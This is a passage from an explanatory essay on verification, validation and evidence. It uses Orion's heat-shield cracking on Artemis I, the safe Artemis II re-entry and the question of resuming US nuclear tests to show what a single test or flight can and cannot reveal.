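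In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification, Navy Times reported. The same week, a State Department official said the administration was still working out how to carry out Trump's order and did not rule out full underground nuclear explosions. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the blast to allegations that China tests in secret. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration was also pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

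### Predicting how fast a heat shield wears away

Before Orion's problems arose, the National Research Council committee used a similar capsule as a case study in predicting something nobody can measure beforehand. A capsule returning from space hits the air at more than 20 times the speed of sound. Its ablative heat shield protects it by slowly charring and wearing away, and if the whole shield wears away, the capsule burns up. The PECOS Center at the University of Texas at Austin wanted to predict how fast the shield would wear at peak heating. Laboratories can't fully reproduce those conditions, and flying every possible route would cost too much.

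The team began with verification, using a method that works even when nobody knows the exact solution to the equations. They chose a convenient formula and worked out what extra term would make it an exact solution. They added that term to the program's equations and checked whether the program returned the formula. The program divides space into a grid, and halving the spacing should have cut the error to a quarter. At first the error didn't shrink towards zero, and the team found a mistake in the turbulence equations. After they corrected it, the error still shrank too slowly, and they found a second, long-standing mistake in a software library they were using.

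For validation, the team planned a hierarchy of tests, starting with tests of single processes. A test of turbulence alone can't measure how fast a shield wears, so they chose a stand-in, the rate at which turbulent air heats the capsule's surface. This is a sensible choice because that heat drives the wear.

The choice of quantity to predict limits what such a study can reveal. A model could perfectly predict the rate of wear at peak heating but fail to predict whether pieces of the shield would crack off at some other time, as they did on Orion.

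### Why Orion's shield cracked

In December 2022 Orion returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Its heat shield is about 5 m across and consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that contains silica fibres and was first developed for the Apollo capsules (National Geographic, *Artemis II's last test*). Inspectors found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off in fragments instead of wearing away as predicted (Spaceflight Now, *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*).

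The cabin had stayed at about 24 °C, and NASA says a crew would have been safe, but the prediction about the heat shield had failed. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* quotes a warning from NASA's inspector general that a repeat of the shield damage could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reports unexpected melting in the bolts that join the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft.

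NASA's engineers traced the cracks to trapped gas. Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which has to escape through the material. Orion had made a "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then entered again. Between the two entries the outside heating eased, but the heat already inside the Avcoat continued to produce gas. Most of the Avcoat wasn't permeable enough to let the gas out, so the pressure rose until the outer layer cracked.

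NASA had tested for a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. Strong heating quickly turns the surface into porous char, which lets the gas escape. The gentler heating of the real flight did more damage because it still produced gas but formed char more slowly. Engineers often assume that a part which survives a harsh test will survive an easier one. This assumption works for a simple beam under a steady load, but it is unsafe when the process that protects a part depends on harsh conditions.

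The investigators took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 thermal tests. Some of the tests used an arc jet, a facility that blasts material with electrically heated gas. After improvements to the facility, they could reproduce the heating of the flight and make the Avcoat crack. The flight itself also provided a useful comparison, because a few areas of the shield happened to be permeable.

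| Avcoat | Heating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground tests before Artemis I | Stronger than in flight | Wore away as expected |
| Most of the Artemis I shield | Skip entry | Cracked and lost char in many places |
| Permeable areas of the same shield | Skip entry | No cracking or char loss |
| Impermeable Avcoat in later ground tests | Matched to Artemis I | Cracked |

This is strong evidence for NASA's explanation. The permeable areas went through the same flight as the rest, so the skip entry alone can't account for the damage. Those areas might have differed in some other way, but the engineers then tested a block with a permeable half and an impermeable half in the arc jet. NASA reports that this test helped confirm the cause. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director, agreed.

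### Flying a crew with the same shield

NASA decided to fly four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with a shield of the same design, and to change the route home to eliminate the skip. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields, called this "playing Russian roulette", according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, expressed "full confidence" in the shield in January 2026 after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts.

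The two sides could agree on what caused the damage and still disagree about the flight. NASA had to use tests on blocks and a flight on a different route to predict how an entire shield would behave on a route that no Orion shield had flown. Hill's team had endorsed the explanation of the damage, but that did not show that the remaining risk was small enough for a crew. Another uncrewed flight would have tested the prediction directly.

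Besides its theory about gas, NASA had run wind-tunnel tests to see how missing pieces of char would affect the shield, and Artemis I had shown that a badly cracked shield could still protect the cabin. These were good reasons to expect the crew to survive. But they don't provide a precise figure for the risk, and more arc-jet tests could not determine how much risk is acceptable.

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield lost fewer and smaller pieces of char than on Artemis I, in line with the arc-jet tests. Orion's speed on reaching the atmosphere was within one mile per hour of the prediction. That prediction had never been in doubt, because the speed depends mainly on gravity and not on an embedded model of charring Avcoat.

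In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. Inspectors had counted nine places with char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, as *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) also reported. *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that NASA credited the shorter route through the atmosphere. Engineers were still testing samples from the shield and analysing X-ray scans.

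### What one flight can show

The astronauts' safe return is only weak evidence that Camarda was wrong. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver has a five in six chance of surviving. Before the flight, a person might have thought the risk of losing the crew was equally likely to be one in six or practically zero. The safe return would raise their probability that the risk was practically zero only from 50% to 55%.

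The condition of the shield is better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied much less cracking. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage had an 80% chance of falling to about a tenth of its earlier level if the explanation was right, and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Seeing that drop would then raise the odds that the explanation was right from even to four to one. This is why a flight that confirms a specific, risky prediction is much stronger evidence than one that only ends well.

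Even so, the new route changed the heating throughout re-entry, so less damage could also be consistent with other explanations. For example, if repeated heating and cooling had cracked the Avcoat, removing the skip would also have reduced the damage. The flight alone is not evidence against that explanation, but the comparison between permeable and impermeable Avcoat is.

The good result does not automatically carry over to the next shield either. NASA has changed the Avcoat for Artemis III to make its permeability more consistent. NASA's *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026) describes the crew inspecting their capsule in November 2026, so the new material has not yet protected anyone. The gas explanation is a good reason to expect it to do better, but the engineers still have to check that the change hasn't weakened the material or made it worse in some other way.

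The same distinctions apply to a nuclear test. If an aged warhead exploded, that would be only weak evidence that the rest of its type were reliable. The explosion would test the simulations better if the scientists had shared a narrow prediction of the energy released, at least with one another, before firing the warhead. A failure would prove that something was wrong, as Artemis I did, but the cause would be harder to find. Orion's engineers could cut up and examine the recovered shield, which had sensors at several depths. After a nuclear test, scientists would have instrument readings and debris, and they would have to infer most of what had happened inside the warhead using the same kind of simulation that had just failed.
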